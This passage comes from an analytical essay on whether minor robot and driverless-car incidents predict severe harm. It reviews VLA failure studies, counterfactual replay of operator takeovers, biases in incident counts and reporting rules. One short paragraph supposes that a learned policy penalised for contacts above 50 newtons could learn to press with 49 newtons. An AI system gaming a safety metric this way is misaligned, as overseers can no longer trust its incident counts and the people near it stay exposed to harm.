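*SAFE* (2025) offers a more general reason to expect shared causes. It examined the internal activations of three VLAs during simulated household tasks. When a run failed, for example because the robot dropped a pot, the activations moved into the same "failure zone" whatever the task. A small network trained on some tasks could therefore detect failures on others. It scored 78 on unfamiliar tasks, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, against 74 for the best alternative. If dropping a pot and missing a shelf produce similar activations, they may share a cause that an engineer could fix.

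The labels limit this conclusion, because *SAFE* marked a run as failed if the robot did not complete the task. A dropped sponge and a dropped knife get the same label, and a run that completes the task but hurts someone counts as a success. The statistical guarantee also limits only how often the detector interrupts a successful run, not how often it misses a failed one.

Task failures and physical danger were clearly related in two simulation studies. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked 18,000 simulated runs against limits on contact force, pushing aside unrelated objects, tilting a held object and the arm hitting itself. The robot broke at least one limit in 58% of failed runs and 22% of successful ones. *SafeManip* (2026) found that failed runs had 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per opportunity as successful ones. But 3,324 of the *SafeVLA-Bench* runs succeeded while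 breaking a limit, and a count of failed tasks would miss them.

### Weaker agents as guides to stronger ones

Before VLAs existed, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind used frequent failures to find rare ones in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018). They trained one agent to drive a simulated car and another to keep a simulated humanoid standing. The car failed if it hit a wall, and the humanoid failed if it fell. The fully trained humanoid fell about once in 110,000 attempts. Testing it from random starting positions would take more than 300,000 attempts, longer than its whole training, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall.

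Agents fail much more often early in training. Uesato and colleagues recorded each starting condition $x$, the stage of training $\theta$ and whether the agent failed, and trained a network to predict the probability of failure, $f(x,\theta)$. To find a failure, they drew many random starting conditions and ran the final agent from the one that looked worst. To estimate how often the final agent fails, they accepted each random start with probability $f^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is a tuning constant. They then ran the agent from the accepted starts and corrected for having chosen difficult ones:

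$$\hat{p} = \frac{Z}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{C_t}{f(x_t)^{\alpha}}$$

$C_t$ is 1 if run $t$ failed and 0 otherwise, and $Z$ is the average of $f^{\alpha}$ over ordinary random starts. The correction keeps the estimate right on average even if the network predicts badly, as long as $f$ is never zero where failures can happen, but bad predictions make the estimate noisier.

| Simulated runs needed | Car | Humanoid |
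|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, random starts (median agent) | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, using the predictor (median agent) | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate within a factor of three, random starts | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure rate within a factor of three, using the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The method relies on the weaker agents failing in related ways to the final one. In the simplest case,

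$$f(x,\theta) = g(x)\,h(\theta)$$

so that the risk is the difficulty of the situation multiplied by the weakness of the agent. Training then removes failures everywhere in proportion, and the early ones show where the last ones will be. This is the common-cause hypothesis applied to versions of one agent. Uesato and colleagues say that their approach is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones. In these two worlds the assumption held up well. They compared their estimates with failure rates from 5 million runs of the car and 20 million of the humanoid, and a large group of new failures in the final agents would have spoiled the agreement.

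But the experiment scored every failure the same, whether the humanoid collapsed gently or crashed down. It therefore supports using frequent failures to find rare ones, which is a weaker claim than that minor failures predict severe ones. Each agent also did only one task, in an environment that never changed.

Later searches for failures have begun to distinguish degrees of severity. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) searched for situations that a commercial truck's driving software would handle dangerously, and found nine collisions and ten near misses in 300 simulated runs. Four of the collisions were physically unavoidable, and the software caused the other five. These counts can't be used to estimate the ratio of near misses to collisions in ordinary driving, because the search steered the simulation towards collisions.

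### When is a cause severe-only?

How likely a cause is to produce minor incidents before severe harm depends on its conditional severity $p$, the probability that an incident it causes is severe. If its incidents are independent, the chance of at least $k$ minor ones before the first severe one is $(1-p)^k$. A slip with $p$ = 1/1,000 has a 90% chance of causing at least 100 minor incidents before a severe one. At $p$ = 1/2, the first incident has an even chance of being severe, and the chance of at least five minor incidents before a severe one is only 3%.

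A cause is strictly severe-only if $p$ is 1, which is probably unusual. More often a cause has harmless cases that aren't recorded as incidents. A robot that hands a knife to a toddler may do so several times before the child is cut, and its log will show successful deliveries. Anyone counting only crashes would likewise miss the harmless cases of the Cruise taxi's pull-over manoeuvre and Uber's changing labels for a pedestrian. Recording the right event would reveal such cases, but an investigator has to think of that event first.

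A cause can also be rare even if it produces minor harm as well as severe harm. A fault that occurs once in 10 million hours and usually causes a bruise will most likely first appear as a bruise, but a fleet with 2 million hours has about an 80% chance of never having had the fault.

### Doing the wrong thing well

A robot can misunderstand an instruction, or it can understand a harmful instruction and carry it out. Many misunderstandings are harmless. *Body and Soul* (2026) examined 193 of 893 failed runs of Xiaomi-Robotics-1, a VLA, on simulated kitchen tasks. After weighting by type of task, it attributed 43% of failures to decisions (24% to going for the wrong object and 19% to losing track of the order of steps or of progress) and 53% to physical errors, such as a bad grasp. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) also lists mixing up objects and mixing up tasks among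 ten types of failure.

Whatever causes a robot to bring the wrong jar could also cause it to bring drain cleaner instead of syrup. Wrong-jar errors are therefore worth counting, ideally along with how often a dangerous container was within reach.

In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs of simulated tasks that need almost the same movements but differ in whether doing them is safe, such as placing a power bank on a tray or on a stove. They trained four vision-language-action models (VLAs) only on demonstrations of the safe tasks, then compared an early version of each model with the final one on ten pairs.

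As the policies got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the dangerous ones. In the pair of tasks that involved pouring near electronics, the early version of $\pi_0$, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, completed neither task. The final version succeeded in 24% of attempts at the safe task and 18% at the dangerous one. The link was weaker elsewhere. NORA, another of the four policies, succeeded in 15% of attempts at a safe microwave task but only 3% at its dangerous counterpart, which involved an egg. Chen and colleagues also found the pattern on a real Franka arm, using five pairs of tasks.

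Here the relation between minor and severe failures is reversed. The early policy was harmless because it fumbled the power bank. A manager who tracked dropped objects would see steady improvement across versions while the robot became more likely to start a fire. Chen and colleagues partly correct for clumsiness by recording a *commit*, the moment when the movement becomes nearly irreversible, even if the robot then misses. Counting commits would have revealed the danger in the clumsy version.

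The experiment doesn't measure injuries or how often people would give such instructions, and success rates of 15 to 24% are far too low for a commercial product. But the mechanism doesn't depend on low skill, and a more capable policy would presumably complete more of the dangerous tasks unless its makers had trained it to refuse. Refusal training with examples from the same simulator had limited benefit, because the policies learned superficial cues and failed when the safe and dangerous versions of a task looked or sounded alike.

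*SafeStage* (2026) tested four policies on hazards before, during and after a task, and 23.9% of all runs completed the task while violating the safety requirement. When prompts described the specific hazard, 73% of the successful runs still violated the requirement. *SAFE* would have labelled all of these unsafe runs as successes.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), which introduced the ASIMOV benchmark, instead tests the judgement of the general-purpose models behind such robots. Automatically revising one written list of rules raised its agreement with the benchmark from 68.7% to 80.6%. The benchmark is useful for studying this mechanism because it can reveal a fault, such as approving of microwaving an egg in its shell, before any robot has moved. However, it does not measure the rate of physical harm.

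### Unfamiliar input

A policy can output anything when it sees images unlike its training data, including a violent movement. If those images never occur in ordinary use, minor incidents from that use carry no information about how the policy would respond to them. A kitchen robot might work gently for a year and then swing its arm violently when a cable comes loose.

In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) simulated something close to this. They gave $\pi_{0.5}$ (a successor to $\pi_0$) and Nvidia's GR00T either a black image or a frozen one from one of the robot's two cameras. The table shows results for $\pi_{0.5}$ when the wrist camera failed at the start of the run.

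| | Working cameras | Black wrist camera | Frozen wrist camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 95.3% | 21.3% | 0% |
| Moved an unrelated object by more than 2 cm | 2.0% | 5.3% | 42.7% |
| Contact force above 100 N for at least a quarter of a second | 0% | 0% | 36.0% |
| A joint exceeded its speed limit | 0% | 0% | 38.0% |

With working cameras, the robot had no long, forceful contacts and no excessive speeds, so there were no such events to extrapolate from. With a frozen camera, both happened in more than a third of runs. The two faults also look similar to anyone who measures only task success. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025), for example, predicts how well a policy will perform under changed conditions by running it only in normal ones. Even if it correctly predicts that success will collapse, it doesn't predict whether the arm will hesitate or slam into the table.

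The black image did less harm than the frozen one, even though it is more obviously unfamiliar. A frozen image looks normal, and only its failure to change is wrong. The commands stayed almost identical to normal ones for the first second, then drifted until they pointed in unrelated directions after two and a half seconds. A half-second freeze therefore probably causes no bump and goes unreported, although a longer freeze could be dangerous. Camera freezes are close to a severe-only cause if only bumps are counted, but a log of camera dropouts would contain many precursors.

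The results on a real robot only partly matched those in simulation. In ten trials per condition on a small arm, either fault in the wrist camera stopped the robot from completing its task. With the fixed camera blacked out, it succeeded nine times, but in two of those nine trials it touched something it should not have. When images froze, the arm did not consistently move closer to its joint limits, although it had in simulation.

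Fan and colleagues found that strong contacts also come with little warning within a run. The force typically stayed above the 200-newton limit for 0.05 seconds in tabletop tasks and 0.2 seconds in kitchen tasks, with little gradual rise beforehand. Objects pushed out of place or tilted stayed that way for one to three seconds. The simulator smooths out short impacts, so the exact forces are unreliable.

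Driving software can also fail in situations that look easy. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) found simulated failures of Apollo, an open driving system, that began with the other vehicle more than 150 metres away and nearly 25 minutes from a collision at current speeds. No reasonable definition of a near miss would include that moment. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) tested eight open autopilots for "rationality", meaning that an autopilot that passes a difficult test also passes easier ones of the same kind. Most lacked this property. A robot that stops for a running child might therefore fail to stop for a walking one, and an evaluator can't assume that performance in easy situations predicts performance in hard ones, or the reverse.

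Unfamiliar input can make a robot safer. *ShieldVLA* (2026) adds a learned critic that estimates how safe the current situation is and steers the robot away when the estimate falls too low. Under unusual colours and lighting, the critic's estimates fell, so it intervened earlier, and in one simulated navigation task the robot became safer than in familiar conditions. This doesn't conflict with the dead-camera result, because purple obstacles and dim light are mild changes compared with losing a camera. Together, the two results suggest that the reaction to unfamiliar input depends on the design, so it needs to be tested in each one by causing the fault on purpose.

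### A limiter between the policy and the person

Many robots have a separate device that caps speed or force whatever the policy commands. If the policy orders a dangerously fast movement, the limiter turns it into a slow one, and the result is a stop or a light bump. Severe harm then needs two things to go wrong:

$$\text{rate of unlimited fast movements} = d \times q$$

Here $d$ is how often the policy demands too much speed, and $q$ is the probability that the limiter fails when the demand comes.

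In the fleet of 500 robots with 2 million hours a year, if the policy demands too much speed once per 1,000 hours, the limiter has to act 2,000 times a year. With $q$ at one in 10,000, one unlimited movement happens every five years. If a faulty batch of limiters raises $q$ to one in 100, there are 20 a year. The number of light bumps barely changes, because it depends on the policy and not on the limiter.

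The bumps still provide information about $d$, one of the two factors in the product. Halving $d$ also halves the number of unlimited movements, provided that $q$ stays the same. If the limiter has worked all 2,000 times in a year's log, the rule of three implies that $q$ is probably below 3/2,000, which allows up to three unlimited movements a year. A year without an unlimited movement gives the same bound, so counting limiter actions does not tighten it. Engineers can get a much tighter bound on $q$ by triggering the limiter 30,000 times on a test bench, where a failure would hurt nobody.

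The calculation doesn't hold if one fault causes both the demand and the limiter's failure. In tests by Suh and colleagues, a frozen wrist camera made GR00T exceed a joint's speed limit in 82% of runs. If a voltage drop froze the camera and also disabled the circuit that monitors speed, the limiter would fail when it was needed. It may have handled thousands of ordinary demands, but its power supply was working during all of them. Such a failure is less likely if the limiter shares no sensors, power or software with the policy.

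### Retraining on logged incidents

Robot makers want to feed incidents back into training, which may be the strongest reason to distrust a severity ratio for a learned policy. *Physical AI* describes a fleet that uploads every operator takeover and every pull with unusual force, but only a sample of routine successes. Training removes frequent failures because they produce many examples, but a failure that has never happened produces none.

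Suppose a fleet has 2,000 incidents a year from common causes, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of severe harm, and a total of one incident a year from various rare causes, half of which end in severe harm. That makes 0.7 severe cases a year, or about one per 2,860 incidents. Retraining removes 95% of the common incidents and none of the rare ones. The fleet now has 101 incidents and 0.51 severe cases a year. Applying the old ratio to those 101 incidents would give an estimate of 0.035 severe cases a year, too low by a factor of about 14.

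An agent can pass tests on past incidents simply because it has learned to handle those incidents. Uesato and colleagues saw this when, as an alternative to their predictor, they reran the final agents from the exact starting conditions that had caused failures in training. For the median humanoid, this found a fall in 10,000 attempts, much faster than random testing. But one of the five humanoids had learned to handle every old failure and still fell elsewhere. The car also passed all of its usable old cases.

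Learning from human corrections may also do more to fix mild errors than severe ones. When *ARMADA* (2025) detects a failure, it rewinds the robot to an earlier position and asks a person to take over. It rewinds first because some states, such as a mug lying on its side, are hard even for people to recover from. Over three rounds, its success rate rose more than four times as much as with an earlier method. But if a robot crushes someone's finger in a tenth of a second, nobody has time to take over, so the mistake is unlikely to produce a good example of the correct action.

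Retraining can also create failures. *F4R* (2026) retests its policy after each round of retraining and collects failures that "persist or emerge anew" for the next round. Suh and colleagues trained policies with blacked-out cameras. This restored task success in some conditions but increased unintended contact in others.

The best counterexample comes from Fan and colleagues, who measured severity before and after retraining a policy. They took 1,600 runs of $\pi_{0.5}$ on simulated tabletop tasks and formed 607 pairs of successful runs. The two runs in each pair began from the same starting position, but only one respected all limits. They trained the policy to prefer the safe run in each pair and tested it on 200 new starting positions.

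Each run received a severity score from 0 to 1 for its worst violation. A force of 200 newtons scores 0, 300 scores 0.5, and 400 or more scores 1, with similar scales for the other limits. Averaged over three repetitions of the training, the share of unsafe runs fell from 15.0% to 9.2%, and the mean severity score across all runs fell from 0.107 to 0.060. Dividing the mean score by the share of unsafe runs gives the average severity of an unsafe run, which fell from about 0.71 to 0.65. Violations became rarer and slightly milder, as we would expect if minor and catastrophic failures shared causes.

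This evidence comes from one policy on one set of tasks. In the main benchmark, which used the same tasks, most of the policy's violations were objects pushed more than 5 millimetres out of place, while forces above 200 newtons occurred in only 1% of runs. The simulator also contained no people, so a force of 400 newtons on a cupboard door could not injure anyone. Success in training a robot to displace fewer objects may therefore be weak evidence about its risk of crushing someone's hand.

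### A test that would settle it

The research on VLAs mostly answers a different question, because it was designed to find out why robots fail at tasks.

| Study | What it recorded | Was severity measured? |
|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Any collision or fall | No |
| *SAFE* | Whether the task failed | No |
| *Body and Soul* | Causes of failed tasks | No |
| *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* | Types of failed tasks | No |
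| *Predictive Red Teaming* | Performance under changed conditions | No |
| *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* | Judgements about safety | No physical harm |
| Chen and colleagues | How far the robot got with a dangerous task | Progress only, no injuries |
| Suh and colleagues | Forces, speeds, drops, moved objects | Physical measures, no people |
| Fan and colleagues | How far a run exceeded a safety limit | A score from 0 to 1, no people |

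A policy's apparent rate of violations depends heavily on which events are recorded. *Body and Soul* classified only 0.3% of Xiaomi-Robotics-1's failures as violations of a task constraint. Fan and colleagues ran the same policy on kitchen tasks from the same family of simulations, and it broke a safety limit in half of all runs, including 46% of the successful ones.

A proper test would compare the causes of incidents at each level of severity. Investigators would collect every incident from a fleet, from near misses to deaths, and trace each to the earliest error that led to it, as *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) does for failed tasks. If a poor grasp makes the arm drift into a shelf, the cause is the grasp. The people who assign causes should see the log only up to the moment before contact, since knowing that someone lost a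 finger could change what they look for. The method in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) could speed up the sorting. It automatically grouped 1,500 dashcam videos of human drivers' crashes and near misses, and its groups closely matched the US Department of Transportation's list of pre-crash situations.

The result is a table with causes as rows and severity levels as columns. If minor and severe failures share causes, each cause should account for a similar proportion of cases in every column, after allowing for how often it occurs near people or at speed. A cause with entries only in the last column may be one that produces only severe harm. If such a cause is behind 10% of severe harm, investigators need 29 severe cases for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With only Waymo's three serious crashes, they would have about a one-in-three chance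 of missing a cause behind 30% of severe harm.

A comparison at one point in time can't show what happens when engineers change the policy, so the test also has to follow successive versions. For version $v$, let $m_v$ be the rate of minor incidents, $T_v$ the exposure and $S_v$ the number of severe cases. Investigators would fit

$$\mathbb{E}[S_v] = T_v\, c\, m_v^{\,b}$$

If severe harm falls in proportion to minor incidents, $b$ is 1. If severe harm doesn't change when minor incidents fall, $b$ is 0. The national figures for American workplaces, where injuries fell much faster than deaths, would give a $b$ of about 0.3. Chen and colleagues' policies would probably give a negative $b$ if fumbles count as the minor incidents and completed dangerous tasks as the severe ones. Fitting $b$ separately for each cause would be better, because a policy could have a $b$ near 1 for slips and near 0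 for frozen cameras.

The policy versions being compared must run in the same places, at the same speeds and with the same limiter, or a change in these conditions will look like a change in the policy. Investigators should also set the severity levels and the list of causes before they see the newer versions' results.

There seems to be no published test of this kind on deployed robots, although companies may have run one privately. Such a test would be hard because severe cases are rare. To tell whether they halve when minor incidents do, investigators would want at least 20 severe cases under the older version, and even a fall from 20 to 10 could be chance. At one severe case per 10 million hours, 20 cases take 200 million hours, or a century for the fleet of 500. Driverless taxis could reach 20 cases much sooner if their operators kept one version long enough.

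Researchers could already simulate the test by running ten successive versions of a policy in a kitchen with simulated people, injecting camera faults and dangerous instructions at known rates, and recording forces on hands and heads. Existing data suggest that the ratio of severe to minor incidents would vary between tasks. Fan and colleagues' policies succeeded while breaking a limit in 17.9% of tabletop runs and 25.1% of kitchen runs, but reached the highest severity score in 7.1% of tabletop runs and 4.5% of kitchen runs. The tabletop ratio would predict 10% for the kitchen, more than double the actual figure. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, which gives the top score whenever the arm hits itself, however gently. The rest presumably comes from the mix of causes of failure, which differs between wiping a table and opening a cupboard.

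## Which minor incidents should be counted, and what distorts the count?

Researchers who recorded different events found very different violation rates for the same robot policy. A company that counts its own robots' incidents also chooses which events to count, and it has a reason to pick the definition that gives the lower number. It should therefore write down the definition before it starts counting.

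### What a usable count needs

Two people watching the same robot will often disagree about whether it nearly hurt someone, so incidents should be counted by criteria that an instrument can measure.

| Trigger | Example of a rule | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Contact force | The arm presses on anything with more than 50 newtons | Cuts from a knife in the gripper, which take little force |
| Separation distance | A part moving faster than 0.5 metres per second comes within 10 cm of a person | Anyone the sensors fail to detect |
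| Unplanned stop | A person or the safety system halts the robot | Dangerous moments in which nothing stopped it |
| Entry with the power on | Someone opens the cell door while the arm can move | People who climb over the fence |

The count depends heavily on the exact threshold. *RAVE Checklist* (2024), by Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues from universities, insurers and driverless-car companies, recommends how to compare driverless cars with human drivers. On this point it cites a study of Waymo's crashes in which an estimated 48% changed the car's speed by less than one mile per hour. A company that decided afterwards to ignore such crashes would cut its count by about half.

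Even a measured trigger for counting an incident can depend on the machine's design. Scanlon and colleagues point out that operators often have driverless cars towed after light crashes because a sensor has broken, when a person could have driven an ordinary car home. Counts of unplanned robot stops have the same problem. If engineers make a safety scanner more sensitive, the robot stops more often, although it has probably become safer.

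The counting period should also be set in advance. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) ended its record of driverless miles in September 2020 to include the only crash in that mode. That choice made Waymo look worse, but a company could just as easily end the period the day before a crash.

The count also needs a measure of exposure, preferably the hours the robots run with someone within reach. If a warehouse moves its robots from the night shift to the day shift and people are nearby for 20% of the running time instead of 5%, bumps per running hour will roughly quadruple without any change in the robots. The log should therefore record who was near the robot, how far away they were and what it was carrying.

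Scanlon and colleagues recommend reporting incidents per unit of exposure rather than exposure per incident. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash prevents 50% of crashes, while the same 250,000-mile gain from 750,000 to 1 million prevents only 25%.

### People and sensors miss different incidents

Workers leave small bumps unreported because they forget them, think them too trivial or worry about being blamed. A robot with force sensors can log every contact above the threshold, whether or not anyone reports it.

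Automatic logging can make robots appear to have more incidents than machines whose makers rely on people to report them. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, warns on its crash data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, that a maker whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one whose cars don't, because it learns of more of them. Driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while the driver watches the road, are mostly in privately owned cars, so the maker may never learn of a crash unless the owner reports it.

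In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA expects about 3,700 reports a year of the more serious crashes involving driver-assistance systems, which are in millions of cars, and about 2,800 involving driverless cars, which are far fewer. Each driverless car also covers many more miles in automated mode, and its operator has to report any crash after which a vehicle is towed away. The reports don't show how much of the difference comes from how the cars drive and how much from how crashes are recorded.

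Automatic logs have a worse gap. If a robot's cameras fail to detect a person, the software can't measure her distance from the robot, so the arm can swing past her head at full speed without the log recording a near miss. These are some of the most informative events, because the robot would have done nothing to avoid her. Cruise's software misclassified its collision with a pedestrian as a side impact, so even an actual contact can be logged in the wrong category.

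Sensors that the policy doesn't use can close part of the gap. A ceiling camera with its own software, a tag on each worker's vest or a switch on the cell door can all record a close pass that the robot missed. The company can also estimate how much its log misses by comparing it with staff reports. Suppose the log of a 500-robot fleet contains 400 contacts in a year, and staff report 60, of which 48 are also in the log. The log then caught 80% of the contacts that people reported. If it caught 80% of all contacts, there were about

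$$\frac{400 \times 60}{48} = 500$$

of them, and 88 appear in neither record. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by catching some, marking them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. The method assumes that the two records miss contacts independently. A light brush against someone's sleeve is likely to escape both the sensors and the person, so the true total is probably higher than 500.

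### When someone stops the robot

Operators often stop a robot because they think it is about to hurt someone. This protects people, but then nobody knows whether the robot would have stopped by itself. Counting every intervention as a near miss includes many cases where the robot would have done no harm, while excluding them all leaves out the most dangerous moments.

Waymo tried to recover the hidden outcomes by simulating what would have happened if the operator had done nothing. Schwall and colleagues did this for 6.1 million miles that its cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with a trained operator at the wheel. The method, called counterfactual replay, has four steps:

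1. Engineers give a simulator the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the operator took over, along with the recorded sensor data. They run the software version that the car was using at the time.
2. They check whether the simulated car would at any moment have overlapped with the recorded position of another road user.
3. If so, they replace the other person's recorded path with one from a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a crash. Someone following a car that never slowed down had no reason to brake, but would have braked if it had.
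4. If the two still touch, they estimate the severity from the impact speed, the angle and what the car hit.

The simulation produced contact in 27 cases, less than 0.1% of operator takeovers. This implies more than 27,000 takeovers, or at least one every 226 miles on average. Most were not about safety, and counting them all would have given a total more than a thousand times the number of contacts prevented.

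Schwall and colleagues then combined the simulated contacts with the real ones, including one from 65,000 miles of driving without an operator. For two of the real contacts, they used the simulated outcome because it was worse.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| At an angle, as when one car turns across another's path | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
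| Other | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

The operators prevented almost all of the angled crashes but few of the rear-end ones, presumably because braking helps only against a car that pulls out in front. Among human drivers on similar American streets, angled crashes account for 24% of fatal crashes and rear-end crashes for 5%. The operators therefore removed almost all crashes of the more dangerous type from the record. None of the 47 contacts would be expected to cause severe injuries, but the most serious of them, a car turning left across the Waymo's path, happened only in simulation.

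Scanlon and colleagues consider it inappropriate to draw conclusions about driverless operation from the crash record of supervised cars. The same applies to the incident record of a robot tested with a technician holding the stop button.

#### How much depends on the simulated people

The accuracy of replay depends on its model of what people would have done. In one case, a car was driving in the wrong lane towards a Waymo vehicle late at night. The simulated Waymo braked to a halt, and the other car hit it at 29 mph. Schwall and colleagues assumed that the other driver was impaired or exhausted and would not react. If they had assumed an alert driver, there might have been no crash to count.

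For simplicity, their models also give a single response to each situation, which can hide many collisions. Suppose operators stop a mobile robot 1,000 times when it is 0.8 seconds from hitting someone. A simulated person who always steps aside within 0.6 seconds is never hit. But if 30% of real people need longer than 0.8 seconds, the operators prevented about 300 collisions. The simulation would count these if it drew a reaction time at random for each replay from the range seen in real people. Schwall and colleagues mention probabilistic outcomes as a more complex alternative.

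Replay is probably harder for a robot arm than for a car. Recorded sensor data remain roughly valid for a few seconds if the simulated car stays near its real path. But a wrist camera's view changes as soon as the arm moves differently, so a simulator would have to generate the new images. If the robot's sensors never detected the person the operator was protecting, that person will also be missing from the replay.

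### When a low count earns a reward

Suppose a robot fleet bruises ten people in an average year, and its manager gets a bonus if next year's count is eight or lower. If bruises are independent, the manager has a 33% chance of the bonus without changing anything. Reducing the average number of bruises by 20% raises the chance to 59%. Persuading two bruised people not to report is much easier and raises it to 58%.

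A bonus can thus discourage reporting as easily as it improves safety, and a rising count can be a good sign. In the fleet with 400 logged contacts, staff reported 48, or 12%. Suppose the log contains only 300 contacts the next year, while staff make 120 reports, 96 of which match a logged contact. Reports have doubled, but contacts have fallen by a quarter and the share that staff report has risen to 32%. Someone who had only the staff reports would conclude that the robots had become twice as dangerous.

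Automatic logs weaken the incentive to stay silent, but a company can still filter them, often by leaving out crashes that were not its fault. In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, Koopman imagines a driverless car that brakes so unexpectedly that human drivers keep running into it. None of the crashes are legally its fault, but its passengers may be injured twice as often. Koopman also argues that companies have an incentive to blame others, and that they also hold the evidence. He gives the example of a company that blamed a tow truck's "improperly" positioned load after two of its cars hit it on the same trip, and later recalled the software.

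Robot makers could likewise exclude every contact in which the person "walked into the robot". Blame can still be useful for deciding what to fix, and Koopman accepts it as a second measure alongside a count of all crashes. But counting only the incidents that were the test vehicle's fault would have left out most of those in Uber's test programme.

Training a policy to avoid the trigger creates a similar problem. If training penalises contacts above 50 newtons, a policy could learn to press with 49. The company can check for this by logging all contact forces and looking for unusually many just below the threshold.

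### Why a software update breaks the series

An update can change how often a robot bumps into people, which people it bumps into and how hard, so incidents before and after it in effect come from different machines. Schwall and colleagues accounted for this when they replayed the 2019 interventions. They avoided using Waymo's newest software because engineers had improved it using the same interventions, and they thought the results could mislead.

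Pooling versions gives a much larger sample. If the fleet of 500 gets a new version every 400,000 combined hours, or roughly every ten weeks, and a version causes no severe injuries, we can conclude only that its rate of severe injuries is below 7.5 per million hours. Pooling five such versions would lower that bound to 1.5.

Similar counts are weak evidence that two versions are equally safe. Suppose the old version had 80 contacts in its 400,000 hours and the new one had 60. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the data are compatible with the new version's true contact rate being anywhere from 46% lower to 5% higher. To be confident that the rates are within about 20% of each other, the company would need around 230 contacts from each version, even if the observed rates match exactly. Collecting them takes about seven months per version, and the company will have released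 two more updates by then. Counting a more common event, such as passing within 10 cm of someone, would be quicker.

Engineers should install the update on a random half of the robots and run both versions in the same weeks, so that they don't mistake the effects of a busy holiday season for a software fault. They should compare the kinds of incident as well as the total, because a version with fewer light bumps and more fast swings could have the same total. They should also test both versions in situations not used in training and with deliberately broken cameras.

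Passing all of these tests would justify pooling minor incidents, but it would justify pooling severe-injury records only if the tests also cover the causes of severe injuries. The case for pooling is stronger for parts that the update didn't change. For example, a separate speed limiter's record of successful stops can carry over from one version to the next if its hardware and software stay the same and the new policy makes similar demands on it.

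### What companies have to report

American and EU rules mostly require companies to report harm that has already happened.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA, for employers | Death of an employee | 8 hours |
| OSHA, for employers | Hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye | 24 hours |
| NHTSA, for driverless cars | Death, hospital treatment, airbag opening, vehicle towed, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | 5 days |
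| NHTSA, for driverless cars | Certain other crashes with property damage | 15th of the next month |
| NHTSA, for driver assistance | As for the more serious driverless crashes, except towing | 5 days |
| EU AI Act, for providers of high-risk AI | "Serious incident" | 2 to 15 days, once the rules apply |

OSHA's rule, *Reporting fatalities, hospitalizations, amputations, and losses of an eye* (eCFR), doesn't mention robots, and it misses some severe harm. Employers must report a fingertip amputation even without bone loss, but they don't have to report a crushed hand that never regains its grip unless the hospital admits the worker for treatment within 24 hours of the accident. The rule also covers only employees, so it excludes injuries to a child from a household robot.

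NHTSA defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury, so the operator of a driverless car that stops just short of a child has nothing to report. In its 2026 notice, NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses or successful automated interventions because of the extra burden on companies. It also declined to require mileage, saying that its reporting order is an early-warning system and not designed for comparing companies. That is reasonable for finding defects, but outsiders can't calculate a company's crash rate unless it publishes its mileage, as Waymo does.

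AAMVA (2026), the association of American vehicle licensing agencies, objected in a draft comment to the exemption for minor damage when another vehicle hits the driverless car. The exemption can hide cases in which the driverless car failed to detect the approaching vehicle. NHTSA replied to such concerns that "fender bender" reports rarely lead to useful investigations. Both may be right, since investigators can learn little from one minor crash but could discover from a thousand that a car brakes strangely. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would reopen the question of whether to exempt these crashes.

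Article 73 of the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. The Act defines these by their consequences, such as death or serious harm to someone's health, so a near miss would not qualify, even though the European Commission gives early detection of risks as one of the aims in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*. Jones Walker (2025), a law firm, gives the deadlines. The duty was to start in August 2026, but according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, it now begins on 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Which date applies to a robot, if either does, depends on how the Act classifies it.

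The United Nations may go further for vehicles. Its vehicle-regulation forum adopted Regulation 185, on automated driving, in June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A related draft would have manufacturers report "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. These could include near misses, depending on where the thresholds are set.

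Regulators can require reports of near misses if the event is easy to recognise, as with roof falls in American mines. A comparable event for robots might be an arm exceeding its speed limit while someone is within reach. An independent sensor could detect this without anyone having to decide whether it was a near miss.

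## Can each near miss be scored by how close it came to severe harm?

A simple count gives the same weight to a dropped sponge and to a fast arm that narrowly misses someone's head. The main alternative to a fixed severity ratio is to give each cause of incidents its own conditional severity and add up the results, as with the clipped heels and jammed machines in the hypothetical warehouse, plus a term for severe-only causes:

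$$R = \sum_k r_k\,p_k + u$$

$R$ is the rate of severe harm, $r_k$ and $p_k$ are the incident rate and conditional severity of cause $k$, and $u$ is the rate of severe harm from severe-only causes.

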